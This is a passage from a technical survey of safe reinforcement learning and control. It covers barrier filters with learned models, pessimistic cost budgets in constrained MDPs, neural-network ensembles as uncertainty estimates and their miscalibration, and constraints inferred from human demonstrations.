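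predicted effect of the action / error bound on that effect.

The filter has a solution if this ratio is above 1, the actuator is strong enough, and h meets some technical conditions. The condition on the ratio is the same as s < 1 in the boat example. The filter also reduces to a quadratic program, because the worst-case error has a known sign.

Frequent measurements alone don't keep the ratio high. When u = 0, the motor has no effect on the motion, so a measurement gives no information about its strength. Whenever the ratio falls to a threshold, the controller therefore applies an action of at least a calculated size and records the result. If it has to change the filter's action to reach this size, it does so only in the safe direction, for example by braking harder. One such measurement raises the ratio well above the threshold. In the main simulation, the threshold was 1.2 and each of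 these measurements raised the ratio to at least 1.7.

The simulation used a similar cruise-control task, but the effect of the wheel force varied with speed by up to 50% in either direction. The controller needed 116 data points and stopped collecting them after about 13 seconds, when the car had almost settled behind the one in front. A controller that updated its model at regular intervals, without enlarging its actions, had no allowed action after about 6 seconds and then broke the limit. The two controllers differed in both the timing of their measurements and the size of their actions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of each.

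The guarantee holds between two updates with probability 1 − δ. As with repeatedly recalibrated conformal margins, the failure probabilities add up, and with the simulation's δ = 0.01 their sum passes 100% after 100 updates. A much smaller δ would solve the problem and widen the error bound only slightly.

A computer also holds each action constant until its next update, while h keeps changing. Lederer and colleagues add a margin proportional to the time between updates. With updates every 0.01 seconds, the car stayed noticeably farther from the limit. It also never reached its desired speed, even on a clear road, because some of the enlarged actions braked the car. With updates every 0.0001 seconds, these effects nearly disappeared.

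### Gaussian processes that run in real time

Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, use exactly 100 data points to keep the computing time fixed. Half describe the region around the current state, and half preserve the model elsewhere. Each millisecond, the controller adds the newest measurement and discards an old one that is similar to many others. It updates the previous solution instead of recomputing it, which reduces the number of operations from the order of 100³ to the order of 100².

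The unknown part depends only on the state, so the margin does not grow with the action and the filter has an explicit formula. The error bound is deterministic, so no failure probability adds up over thousands of updates, but it requires a known limit on the noise. Gutierrez and Hoagg describe their noise as Gaussian and also as never larger than one standard deviation. A Gaussian variable exceeds that about 32% of the time, so the guarantee applies only to bounded noise. The guarantee also assumes that the actuators can deliver any action the filter computes.

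In one simulation, a pendulum had to follow a target almost up to its limit of 45 degrees. Before any learning, the error bound on its angular acceleration was about 1,005 rad/s², roughly 20 times the true disturbance when the pendulum is at rest at the limit. A filter that kept this initial bound was safe, but the pendulum could follow the target near the limit only with the updated bound. A simulated robot among obstacles showed the same pattern. With the initial bound, the filter intervened all the time and the robot did not reach its goals.

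### Barrier filters around learned policies

Cheng and co-authors combined a barrier filter with reinforcement learning in 2019, using a Gaussian process to estimate the unknown dynamics. Jagtap and colleagues objected that earlier work on learning policies with such filters assumed a known barrier function, gave no formal guarantee for the resulting controller and did not suit systems with limited actions.

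A more recent version gets its margin from measured errors. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, describe the state by a longer list of features, chosen so that a linear model predicts the next values fairly well. The barrier function is linear in these features, so the filter is a quadratic program even for a nonlinear robot. The margin ρ is a high quantile of the model's errors in predicting h on held-out data, and the filter requires

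next h ≥ (1 − η)h + ρ,

where η is between 0 and 1 and plays the role of α. If the model happens to be exact, a policy that pushes towards the limit ends up at h = ρ/η, just as the boat stops 0.3/α short of the line.

In a test where a cart had to balance a pole, the method had no violations in any training run, and its returns matched or exceeded those of the same learner without a filter. On simulated running robots with a speed limit, it reduced violations only in some settings. The margins in these tests were large, and the filter often had no allowed action. When that happens, the filter relaxes the condition just enough to make a solution possible, and Kushwaha and Biron state that the resulting action carries no guarantee. Because ρ is available before training starts, they propose using it to predict where the filter will be ineffective.

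A filter also changes what the policy learns. The robot carries out the filtered action, so Kushwaha and Biron use that action, not the proposed one, to train the network that estimates future reward. They also penalise proposals that the filter would have to change. *CBF-RL* (2025) tested removing the filter after training. A policy trained with both the filter and a safety term in its reward still reached its goal, but one trained with the filter alone performed much worse without the filter.

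If no barrier function is known, a network can learn one from states that a safety sensor labels safe or unsafe, as in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The safety guarantee then holds only if the learned safe set lies inside the real one, and the barrier condition depends on the error of the learned dynamics.

### Tests on real robots

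Most of these results come from simulations. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a four-legged robot crossed a course 3 metres long and 1 metre wide, with a slippery ramp that pushed it sideways. The margin came from 5,000 steps of disturbance data from the same course. The robot consistently broke the limit both without a filter and with a barrier filter that assumed no disturbance. With the margin, it succeeded in 4 of 5 runs. A filter that worked only half the time would do at least that well in about 19% of five-run tests. The data do not cover other terrain.

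*ORN-CBF* (2025) used a simpler margin, a small fixed buffer around each obstacle, on a wheeled robot driving among randomly placed obstacles. Model errors and sensor noise occasionally pushed the learned barrier function slightly below zero, but the buffer was enough to prevent collisions.

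## Tightened budgets on cumulative cost

Barrier functions and safe sets restrict the system's state at every moment, but some harms matter only in total, such as wear on a machine or the time a robot spends in people's way. A constrained Markov decision process limits such harms with a budget on expected total cost. A learner with imperfect estimates can tighten that budget, much as a predictive controller tightens a limit on the state.

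Suppose a delivery robot makes trips of 10 steps. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, depending on how much the robot obstructs people, and the budget for the expected total cost of a trip is 2. The robot plans using estimates of these costs and of where each action leads. If either estimate is even slightly too favourable, a plan with an estimated total cost of 2 will exceed the budget.

### An error bonus or a lower budget

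If the estimated cost of each step is within 0.02 of the true cost, this error adds at most 0.2 over 10 steps. Errors in the transition model can add more, because a wrong prediction at one step affects every later step. Suppose the estimated probabilities of the next states differ from the true ones by at most 0.01 in L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute differences. To compare the estimated total with the true total, replace the estimated transitions with the true ones, one step at a time. Each replacement changes the total by at most 0.01 times the largest cost that can still follow. That cost is 9 after the first step, 8 after the second and 0 after the last, so the transition error adds at most

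0.01 × (9 + 8 + … + 1 + 0) = 0.45.

The true cost can therefore exceed the estimate by up to 0.65, so the robot must plan for an estimated cost of at most 1.35. A sharper argument halves the 0.45, because an L1 error of 0.01 means that at most 0.005 of the probability is on the wrong states. The robot could then plan for an estimated cost of up to 1.575.

The designer can either subtract 0.65 from the budget or keep the budget at 2 and add an error bonus to each step's estimated cost. If the errors are the same everywhere, the two methods impose the same constraint, as with Lim and Yoo's margin.

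Bonuses and a single lowered budget differ when the robot knows some routes better than others. Suppose the budget is 2 and the bonuses add up to 0.1 along a familiar corridor and 0.65 along a new route. With bonuses, a plan can have an estimated cost of up to 1.9 through the corridor and up to 1.35 along the new route. A single lowered budget that covers both routes would limit both to 1.35.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

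Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use error bonuses to keep a learner within its budget while it explores. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, assumes a finite set of states S and actions A, and K episodes of H steps each. The learner estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities by averaging its observations. If it has tried an action N times in a given state at a given step, each of these estimates is within

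β = √(Z/N), where Z = ln(16|S|²|A|HK/δ),

of its true value. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all estimates throughout learning.

The pessimistic cost estimate is the average observed cost plus (1 + H|S|)β. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself. The H|S| covers the transition error, because each of the |S| next-state probabilities can be off by β and the remaining cost is at most H. Using H at every step instead of the number of steps left simplifies the formula but widens the margin. In the robot example, the transition error would take 1.0 from the budget instead of 0.45, and the robot would have to plan for a budget of 0.8.

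The learner also adds a bonus to the estimated reward, which encourages it to explore rarely tried actions. It then solves a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. The cost bonus rules out exploration that might exceed the budget.

At first the cost bonuses may be so large that no policy has a pessimistic cost within the budget τ. The designer therefore has to supply a safe policy whose expected cost c₀ is below τ. The learner repeats this policy until the policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and τ. By then the bonuses are small along the path the safe policy usually takes, so policies that differ slightly from it also have pessimistic costs within τ. Trying those policies reduces the bonuses elsewhere, so the set of allowed policies can grow.

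With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in all K episodes. Earlier algorithms without the pessimism could have a total violation that grows with √K. The guarantee and the budget both apply to expected cost, so a single unlucky trip may still cost 5.

#### How much slack the safe policy leaves

The slack τ − c₀ strongly affects the theorem's bound on regret, the total reward lost relative to the best policy within the budget. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with K, the bound is

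(H³/(τ − c₀)) √(|S|³|A|K).

If the robot's safe policy has a cumulative cost of 1, the slack is 1. If its cumulative cost is 1.9, the slack is 0.1, this bound is ten times larger, and the bound on the number of episodes spent repeating the safe policy is a hundred times larger.

Slack matters because the best policy may fail the pessimistic test. Suppose its true cost equals the budget of 2 and its pessimistic cost is 2.5. The learner can still choose a policy equivalent to following the best policy in some episodes and the safe one in the rest. With a slack of 1, the safe policy's pessimistic cost is at most 1.5, so the best policy's share can be at least 50%. With a slack of 0.1, the safe policy's pessimistic cost can be as high as 1.95, and the guaranteed share falls to 9%. Liu and colleagues make the reward bonus larger when the slack is small, to compensate for the reward lost by mixing.

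The theorem describes how regret grows over very long runs, and its margins are far too wide for ordinary use. Suppose a problem has 10 states, 2 actions, a billion episodes, δ = 0.05 and a safe policy with a cost of 1. Even if every episode followed the same path, the learner would repeat the safe policy for about 140 million episodes before its pessimistic cost fell below 1.5.

### Lowering the budget without a known safe policy

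Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for cases where the designer knows that a safe policy exists but not which one. It lowers the budget by an amount ε that shrinks as episodes accumulate. It subtracts the error bonuses from the cost estimates instead of adding them, so only ε makes the constraint stricter.

The margin ε offsets the total error over many episodes, rather than covering the error in each one. If ε were 1/√k in episode k, the margins would add up to about 200 over 10,000 episodes and about 2,000 over a million. The errors in the estimated cost accumulate at a similar rate, so with suitable constants the margins cancel them, and the total violation stays below a fixed number however long learning continues.

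*Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) uses the same kind of margin in its Safe PSRL algorithm. Like the Bayesian predictive controller of Wabersich and Zeilinger, the learner plans each episode with one model drawn from a probability distribution that it updates with new data. The designer must know a cost c₀ < τ that some policy can achieve under every model in the initial distribution.

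The policy maximises reward minus a weight times cost, and the algorithm adjusts the weight after each episode by comparing the planned cost with the lowered budget. The weight starts at zero, so cost has no effect on the policy in the first episode.

For a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, a budget of 2 and a slack of 1, the formula gives an ε of more than 2,000 in the first episode. The tightened budget is then far below zero, which no policy can meet, so the weight on cost jumps. By the second episode, one unit of cost counts for more than 170 units of reward, although an episode can earn at most 10. The learner then does little except minimise cost under the sampled model. ε stays above 0.5 for more than 20 million episodes.

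A bound on the total violation is a much weaker guarantee than staying within the budget in every episode. Both papers sum the differences between cost and budget over all episodes, so with a budget of 2, an episode that costs 3 and one that costs 1 cancel out. The bound for Safe PSRL also holds only on average over models drawn from the initial distribution, so the violation can be larger for a robot whose true model is unusual.

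### Problems with very many states

The linear program in OptPess-LP has a variable for every combination of state, action and step, which is impractical when there are many states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this dependence on the number of states by assuming that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in d known features. The error bonus then comes from the same type of bound used for linear models in control, and depends on how well past data cover the features of a state and action.

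The OPSE-LCMDP algorithm gives zero violation in every episode with high probability. Instead of solving a linear program, it uses a policy with an adjustable weight on safety. If the policy fails the pessimistic test even at the largest allowed weight, the learner runs the known safe policy for that episode. Otherwise, it searches by bisection for the smallest weight that passes. For K episodes of H steps, an earlier algorithm for linear problems needed computation that grows like Kᴴ, or 10³⁰ for 1,000 episodes of 10 steps, and its total violation could still grow with √K.

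The number of episodes that use the safe policy grows only logarithmically with K. With H = 10 and δ = 0.01, increasing K from a thousand episodes to a million raises the bound on this number by half. The table compares the four algorithms, leaving out logarithmic factors and terms that do not grow with K.

| Algorithm | What the designer supplies | Violation of the budget | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
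| OptPess-LP (Liu and colleagues) | A safe policy and its cost c₀ | None in any episode, with high probability | (H³/slack) √(\|S\|³\|A\|K) |
| OptPess-PrimalDual (Liu and colleagues) | An achievable cost c₀ | Bounded total, with high probability | (H³/slack) √(\|S\|³\|A\|K) |
| Safe PSRL (Kalagarla and colleagues) | An achievable cost c₀ and a distribution over models | Bounded total, on average over models | (H^2.5/slack) √(\|S\|²\|A\|K) |
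| OPSE-LCMDP (Kitamura and colleagues) | A safe policy, its slack and the features | None in any episode, with high probability | (1/slack) √(d⁵H⁸K) |

All four bounds are inversely proportional to the slack. Kitamura and colleagues call it an open question whether an algorithm with zero violation can avoid this dependence. The best known lower bound, which is for the simpler problem of choosing single actions, includes the slack only in a term that does not grow with K.

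### Continuous systems with a fallback policy

Robots have continuous states and actions, so a learner cannot count visits to each state. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, apply the combination of optimism and pessimism to such systems with the SOOPER algorithm. The learner's model predicts the next state, with a standard deviation for each state variable, as a Gaussian process does. The designer supplies a cautious fallback policy, for example one trained in a simulator. The budget d limits the expected discounted cost.

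The pessimistic cost of an action is the expected cost of taking it and then following the fallback policy, with a penalty added at every step:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ (c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖)].

The average runs over paths predicted by the learned model, and ‖σ‖ is the length of the vector of standard deviations. The theorem sets the weight at

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n)β/σ₀,

where n is the number of state variables, β the scaling factor and σ₀ the standard deviation of the noise. C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a limit on the kernel.

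This weight plays the same role as the remaining cost in the robot example. A wrong prediction can affect all later costs, and their discounted sum is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the maximum cost per step. The factor β converts the standard deviation into an error bound. Dividing by σ₀ accounts for noise, because two slightly different predictions lead to almost the same distribution of next states when the noise is large.

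The formula gives very large weights. With γ = 0.99, C̄ = 1, four state variables, β = 2 and σ₀ = 0.1, λ is 5,940. If ‖σ‖ is 0.001 at every step, the discounted penalties add up to 594, although the true discounted cost can never exceed 100. Reducing that sum to 1 would require ‖σ‖ to be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. If each of the four standard deviations shrinks as σ₀/√n, where n is the number of nearby measurements, n would have to be about 14 billion.

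#### Tracking the cost during an episode

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost incurred so far to the pessimistic cost of the proposed action. If the sum is below the budget, the system carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over and, in the proof, keeps control until the episode ends. Suppose the budget is 10, the system has incurred a cost of 4, and discounting is negligible. An action with a pessimistic cost of 5 is allowed, but one with 7 triggers the fallback. The learner can therefore use any part of the budget that the fallback policy would not.

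The learner trains inside its own model, where it can do no real harm. A simulated episode ends when the fallback policy would take over, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would still earn. This gives the learner an incentive to avoid triggering the fallback when a better safe route exists. The reward also includes a bonus for visiting uncertain states. As in OptPess-LP, the size of the bonus accounts for the reward lost to pessimism about cost.

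With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes independent Gaussian noise, known limits on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and a known limit B on the RKHS norm of the dynamics. The fallback policy must meet the budget under every model consistent with the initial data. The proof also assumes that, from every state, the fallback policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best policy within the budget, which is hard to check because the best policy is unknown.

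Wendl and colleagues also prove a regret bound proportional to Γ^(7/2) √N, where N is the number of episodes and Γ is the maximum information gain. Γ must grow more slowly than N^(1/7) for this bound to show that the policy approaches the best one. This condition holds for the squared-exponential kernel, whose information gain grows roughly logarithmically, but can fail for rougher kernels.

#### The weight in the experiments

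In the experiments, the model is an ensemble of neural networks, and the disagreement between their predictions replaces the standard deviation. An ensemble has no RKHS norm bound from which to calculate β, so the formula for λ does not apply directly, and Wendl and colleagues appear to treat λ as a tuning parameter. They tried several values on a task where a cart swings up a pole and must stay within part of its track. Larger values consistently kept the cost within the budget, with only slightly less reward than smaller ones. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the safety seen in the experiments, and a designer with a new task would have to find a suitable λ by testing.

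The main comparison used five simulated tasks, including walking robots, navigation among obstacles and a race car. Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback policies in simulators with incorrect physics, such as the wrong pole length or motor strength, then continued learning with the correct physics. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also relies on a fallback policy, and with two standard methods that have no safety guarantee during learning. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and on each task it matched or beat the other methods that did so. The experiments measured undiscounted total cost, averaged over 128 episodes, whereas the theorem limits discounted cost.

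Part of this safety comes from the fallback policies' own margin, a penalty added to the cost during training wherever simulators with different physics disagreed about the next state. In another test, SOOPER stayed within the budget when random disturbances of up to 0.25 affected actions that range from −1 to 1, although the fallback policies had trained without them. Wendl and colleagues attribute this result to the policies' caution.

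The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres and make 60 control decisions per second. The fallback policy came from a simulator, and learning continued on the real car. Over five runs, the average reward roughly doubled while the average cost stayed within the budget. In a second version, the fallback policy came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, and the cost again stayed within the budget.

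The cost of touching a tyre was the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so a slow brush added much less cost than a crash. A car that stays within a budget on cumulative cost may therefore still touch the tyres.

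## Neural-network ensembles in place of proven error bounds

Like SOOPER in its experiments, most learned systems with many variables estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks instead of from a Gaussian process. Exact Gaussian-process regression is slow with many measurements, and it needs measurements near each input where it predicts. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) controlled a race car whose model had 45 inputs, because it needed past measurements to compensate for delays, and few measurements lie close together in a space that large. In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) add that Gaussian processes model abrupt changes in dynamics poorly, and that a single neural network estimates its own uncertainty poorly.

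The members of an ensemble start training from different random weights, often with different subsets or orderings of the data. They learn nearly the same function where data are plentiful but may disagree elsewhere. No theorem connects the size of their disagreement to the size of their error, so the designer has to choose a rule for converting disagreement into an error margin.

### From disagreement to a margin

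Suppose five models predict that a robot's policy will have a cost per episode of 18, 20, 21, 22 and 29, and the budget is 25. The average of 22 is within the budget. A worst-member rule uses 29 and rejects the policy. A disagreement penalty adds a multiple of the standard deviation, which is 4.2, to the average, so the policy passes with a multiplier of 0.5 and fails with 1. For limits on the state, each model can predict its own tube, and the plan must keep every tube inside the limits.

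A method can select the ensemble member that predicts the highest cost once per episode or again at every step. The 2020 planner by Liu, Zhou and colleagues selects it at every step. If two models each predict one collision, but at different steps, the planner counts two collisions, whereas selecting once per episode would count one. The planner takes the maximum only for cost and averages the members' predictions for reward.

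*Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) limits the disagreement between ensemble members. Its theoretical bound on a policy's cost depends on the model's largest error at any state. The algorithm cannot compute that error, so it uses the average difference between the members' predictions instead, and mixes more real data into training when that average exceeds a cap. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than model-free methods and kept to its constraints about as well. The average can stay under the cap even if the model is badly wrong in one region.

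### LAMBDA

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) applies the worst-member rule to robots that receive only camera images. Its algorithm, LAMBDA, trains one large network to predict what happens next. It records the network's weights at intervals during training, fits a Gaussian distribution to them, and draws five sets of weights from it. This approximates a Bayesian posterior and needs less memory and computation than five separate networks. LAMBDA simulates the policy under each set, then uses the largest of the five cost estimates for the constraint and, to encourage exploration, the largest of the five reward estimates for the objective.

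As and colleagues assume that the true model is one of the plausible models, and they do not prove any safety result. They tested LAMBDA on six simulated tasks from Safety Gym, a standard benchmark, with a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode.

| Task | Cost per episode after training | Average cost per 1,000 steps during training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach goals | 11.2 | 34 |
| Simple robot, reach goals among more obstacles | 9.1 | 43 |
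| Car, reach goals | 23.1 | 36 |
| Simple robot, push a box | 21.4 | 17 |
| Simple robot, press buttons | 21.7 | 38 |
| Four-legged robot, reach goals | 11.4 | 46 |

After training, LAMBDA met the budget on all six tasks, while CPO, a standard constrained learner, exceeded it on all six. LAMBDA also needed 1 or 2 million steps, against at least 10 million for the model-free methods. During training, however, its average cost was above the budget on five tasks. On the other task, it never learned to push the box to the goal because the box hid the goal from its camera.

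A version that averaged the five models for both reward and cost produced policies that were less safe and earned less reward. Since it dropped the optimism about reward along with the pessimism about cost, the comparison doesn't show how much the pessimism contributes to safety.

A successor, CERL, stayed within the budget throughout training on three harder Safety Gym tasks, where LAMBDA and CPO took about 1.5 million steps to come within it. In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, As, Krause and Sukhija (2024) replaced the single network with a true ensemble and used an optimiser whose penalty grows without limit as the worst member's cost approaches the budget. They believe the optimiser was crucial. They also acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether the true model is in the set, and describe the method as robust to model errors rather than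 guaranteed.

### One tube for each network

In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) enforce limits on the state with X-MPSC, a predictive safety filter whose model is an ensemble of five neural networks. Each network predicts the next state and a covariance matrix for the noise, and the filter uses these predictions to compute a tube of ellipsoids for each network. It looks for the action closest to the learner's proposal for which all five tubes stay within the limits and end in a terminal set. If it finds none, it continues with the last successful plan.

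The safety argument assumes that at every planned step the true state lies inside at least one tube. A state between the tubes is also safe because the limits are linear, so if every tube is below a limit, every point between them is too. Gronauer and colleagues call the assumption of an accurate model very strong, since the networks are good approximations only where data exist. They sketch the proof of recursive feasibility and rely on experiments to show that the assumptions hold.

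Two parts of the design make the assumption harder to meet. Each network's single-step ellipsoid extends only one predicted standard deviation from its centre, so at the first planned step, a Gaussian state with exactly the predicted mean and covariance would be past the ellipsoid's edge, in the direction of a given limit, 16% of the time. The terminal set is an estimate. It is the smallest convex set that contains all states from which the filter had found a plan some epochs earlier, and there is no proof that the backup controller works everywhere inside it.

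X-MPSC was tested on four simulated systems (a pendulum, a cart-pole, a two-joint arm and a drone), with five training runs each. It had significantly fewer constraint violations than the five learners it was compared with, and its final reward was only slightly below the best learner's. Adding a rough physics model, with parameters 20% off, to every network cut violations by about a factor of ten, to zero on the pendulum and nearly zero on the drone. Physical knowledge may therefore have mattered more than the ensemble.

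In a separate sweep of 54 settings on the pendulum, larger ensembles led to fewer violations. They also make the filter more cautious, because a single outlying network can rule out a safe action. The filter usually failed to find a plan on at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case for the arm it failed on about 39%. Computing an action for the pendulum took 0.09 seconds with one network and 0.87 seconds with five, while the drone received a new observation every 0.02 seconds.

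### Enforcing the budget on every sampled model

Vignola and colleagues present two versions of their algorithm, SBSRL, and prove safety for only one of them. That version relies on the sampling result of Prajapat and colleagues, by which at least one of enough functions drawn from a Gaussian process is, with high probability, within a tolerance ζ of the truth. The policy's expected cost must then stay below d − Δ under every sampled function, where d is the budget and

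Δ = ζ √n T² C / σ.

Here n is the number of state variables, T the number of steps, C the maximum cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. An error of up to ζ√n in the next state changes the expected remaining cost by at most TC × ζ√n/σ, and summing this bound over the T steps gives Δ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost is then within the budget in every episode. As in the earlier result, the designer must supply an upper bound B on the RKHS norm of the dynamics.

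With four state variables, 100 steps, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires ζ = 0.000005. With B = 2 and δ = 0.01, the required number of sampled functions is then more than 13,700, before adding a much larger term for how closely they must match the truth. The experiments used 30, and the main ones drew the model error afresh at each step instead of keeping each function fixed, which the theorem does not cover. On a pendulum and a cart-pole, this version stayed safe in every episode, while a version that applied the constraint only to the average model violated it on both.

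The second version uses five neural networks and requires the estimated cost under each one to meet the constraint. Vignola and colleagues call it a heuristic that the theorems do not cover, because nothing guarantees that any network is close to the truth. They first trained it on recorded data, then let it learn online on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs per task. It stayed within the budget in every episode and earned more reward than the safe baselines, including SOOPER.

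On a real race car with a cost budget of 15, the method stayed safe over three runs of 75 episodes while improving on its initial policy. A version that used the average cost estimate incurred higher costs during training. In a cart-pole test, five networks were enough for safety, and larger ensembles stayed further below the budget but earned slightly less reward.

### What the worst of five can mean at best

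The most favourable assumption for the worst-member rule is that the true system is exchangeable with the ensemble members, as if it were one more of them. Under this assumption, the true cost of a given policy exceeds all N predicted costs with probability 1/(N + 1), by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction.

| Members | Chance that the true cost exceeds every prediction |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% |
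| 10 | 9.1% |
| 19 | 5.0% |
| 30 | 3.2% |
| 99 | 1.0% |

With five members, the chance that the true cost is above every prediction is one in six, and reducing it to 1% takes 99 members. This probability applies to the system as a whole, not to each episode. If the true cost is above all five predictions, a policy that only just passed the test may exceed its budget on average in every episode until new data correct the models. The calculation also doesn't limit the size of the excess. For a quantity with limits on both sides, such as a room's temperature, the chance that the true value lies outside the range of five predictions is one in three.

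Optimising over policies makes it more likely that the ensemble underestimates the cost. If a learner compares ten policies and the rankings are independent, the chance that at least one policy has a higher cost than all five models predict is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or 84%. The learner is more likely to pick that policy because its predicted cost is too low. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same warning about learned models in general.

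With five members, a disagreement penalty can reduce the chance that the true cost exceeds the estimate to 1%, but only by assuming a shape for the distribution. If the true cost and the members' predictions are independent draws from one Gaussian, the estimate has to be about 4.1 standard deviations above the members' average. In the example with a budget of 25, the estimate would be 39, compared with 29 from the worst member. If the penalty were only 2 standard deviations, the true cost would exceed the estimate about 7% of the time.

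### Why the truth is not another member

The networks in an ensemble differ from each other because of their random initial weights and the order or choice of training data, but they differ from the true system for other reasons. Suppose a delivery robot has only driven on dry floors. All five networks in its ensemble may closely agree that it will have good grip on a wet floor and be wrong, because they all learned from dry-floor data and share an architecture that extrapolates in similar ways.

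When the members of an ensemble share training data, their disagreement can understate the error even in conditions the data covers. If five networks estimate one constant from the same 100 noisy measurements, all of them converge to the sample average, so their disagreement is zero even though the average is still off by about a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. Training each network on a different random resample of the data makes the spread roughly match this error, but it adds no information about conditions missing from the data, such as wet floors.

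An ensemble's spread can greatly understate its error. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined a model of a four-legged robot with an ensemble of five prediction heads. One step ahead, the squared error was 174 times what the heads' spread implied, so the typical error was about 13 times the predicted standard deviation. If the errors were Gaussian, a one-sided margin of two predicted standard deviations would cover the truth about 56% of the time instead of 98%, and the truth would be worse than all five heads' predictions about 46% of the time instead of 17%. Newly trained ensembles of the same type did better, with a factor of 7.6.

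The heads of this model share 89% of their parameters, so they can disagree only about what the shared part represents. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which reproduces the same family of models, cites earlier evidence that such heads understate disagreement. Five fully separate networks were twice as well calibrated after 100 steps but still far too confident. The released model also feeds the average prediction back to every head at each step, which erases their accumulated differences. When each head continued from its own predictions, the share of true values inside the predicted range after 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

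In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, the order of the uncertainties is more reliable than their size. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that even the order can be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. It tested an ensemble of five separately trained models that predict features of future images. Disagreement among the models ranked the errors fairly well when the actions came from the policy that the task was designed for (a correlation of 0.68), but not when the actions were random (0.03). A learner that explores is closer to the random case, which is also where it most needs a margin.

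### The case for using them anyway

These results show that the worst of five ensemble members cannot be read as a probability of safety, but a margin of the wrong size can still reduce violations. In the comparisons by Vignola and colleagues, applying the constraint to every member kept the cost lower than applying it to the average, both in simulation and on the car. The sweep by Gronauer and colleagues also supports this. This evidence justifies only modest claims about reliability. Even if all 25 runs on one task were independent, a method that fails 11% of the time would have about a 5% chance of no failures, and the 25 runs shared only five pretrained starting points.

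If the spread of an ensemble's predictions ranks the errors correctly, a designer can use data to correct its scale. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for learning from recorded data, treats the spread as a reliable proxy for uncertainty in unfamiliar regions, but rescales it with conformal calibration because its scale varies between tasks. A designer who finds that errors on held-out runs are typically 13 times the spread could widen the margin by that factor, and the margin would still vary from state to state.

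If ensemble disagreement no longer ranks errors correctly, scaling it by a single factor cannot fix the ranking, and a factor fitted near the training data may be far too small elsewhere. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* found that, for its image-prediction models, combining disagreement with a score for how close an input is to the training data ranked errors better than disagreement alone. A designer could use such a score to widen the margin or switch to a backup controller when the system moves away from the training data.

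## Safety constraints inferred from demonstrations

An ensemble can estimate the cost a policy will incur only if someone has defined that cost and can measure it. Some limits have never been written down, such as how far a warehouse robot may cut through a loading bay where forklifts work. If people already drive the robot safely, a designer can infer the limit from recordings of their driving, but the inferred limit is uncertain and needs its own margin.

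### Routes that the drivers avoided

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) infers constraints from the fact that if a safe demonstration is the best allowed way to do a task, any better way must break a constraint. Suppose the drivers want short routes, and cutting further into the bay makes a route shorter. Their deepest route goes 3 metres in and is 21 metres long. A route going 5 metres in would be 19 metres long, and the robot could physically drive it. Since the drivers avoided it, it must be forbidden. If the forbidden area is everything beyond a straight line, that line lies between 3 and 5 metres in, and a cautious planner goes no further than 3.

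If the drivers always took the best allowed route, a route that goes 3.1 metres in would be forbidden, and the line would be at exactly 3 metres. Real drivers are less precise, so the method allows a demonstration to be longer than the best allowed route by up to a known fraction. With a fraction of 10%, the best allowed route is at least 21/1.1 ≈ 19.1 metres long. The 19-metre route is shorter than that, so it is still forbidden, but a 20-metre route that goes 4 metres in may be allowed, because the drivers may have missed it.

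The method requires the cost that the drivers minimise, the dynamics, and the start and goal of each task. To find cheaper trajectories, it repeatedly changes a trajectory by a random amount in a random direction, keeping only changes that the system can carry out and that still cost less than the demonstration. It then divides the space into cells and gives each cell a variable that is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. An integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, looks for values that satisfy two rules:

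- the variables along each demonstration add up to 0, and
- the variables along each cheaper trajectory add up to at least 1.

The second rule is weak because it doesn't identify which cells are unsafe. With cells one metre deep, the 5-metre route enters the fourth and fifth cells, which no demonstration entered. Either or both could be unsafe. Changing only a short piece of a demonstration gives more precise information because it adds fewer new cells.

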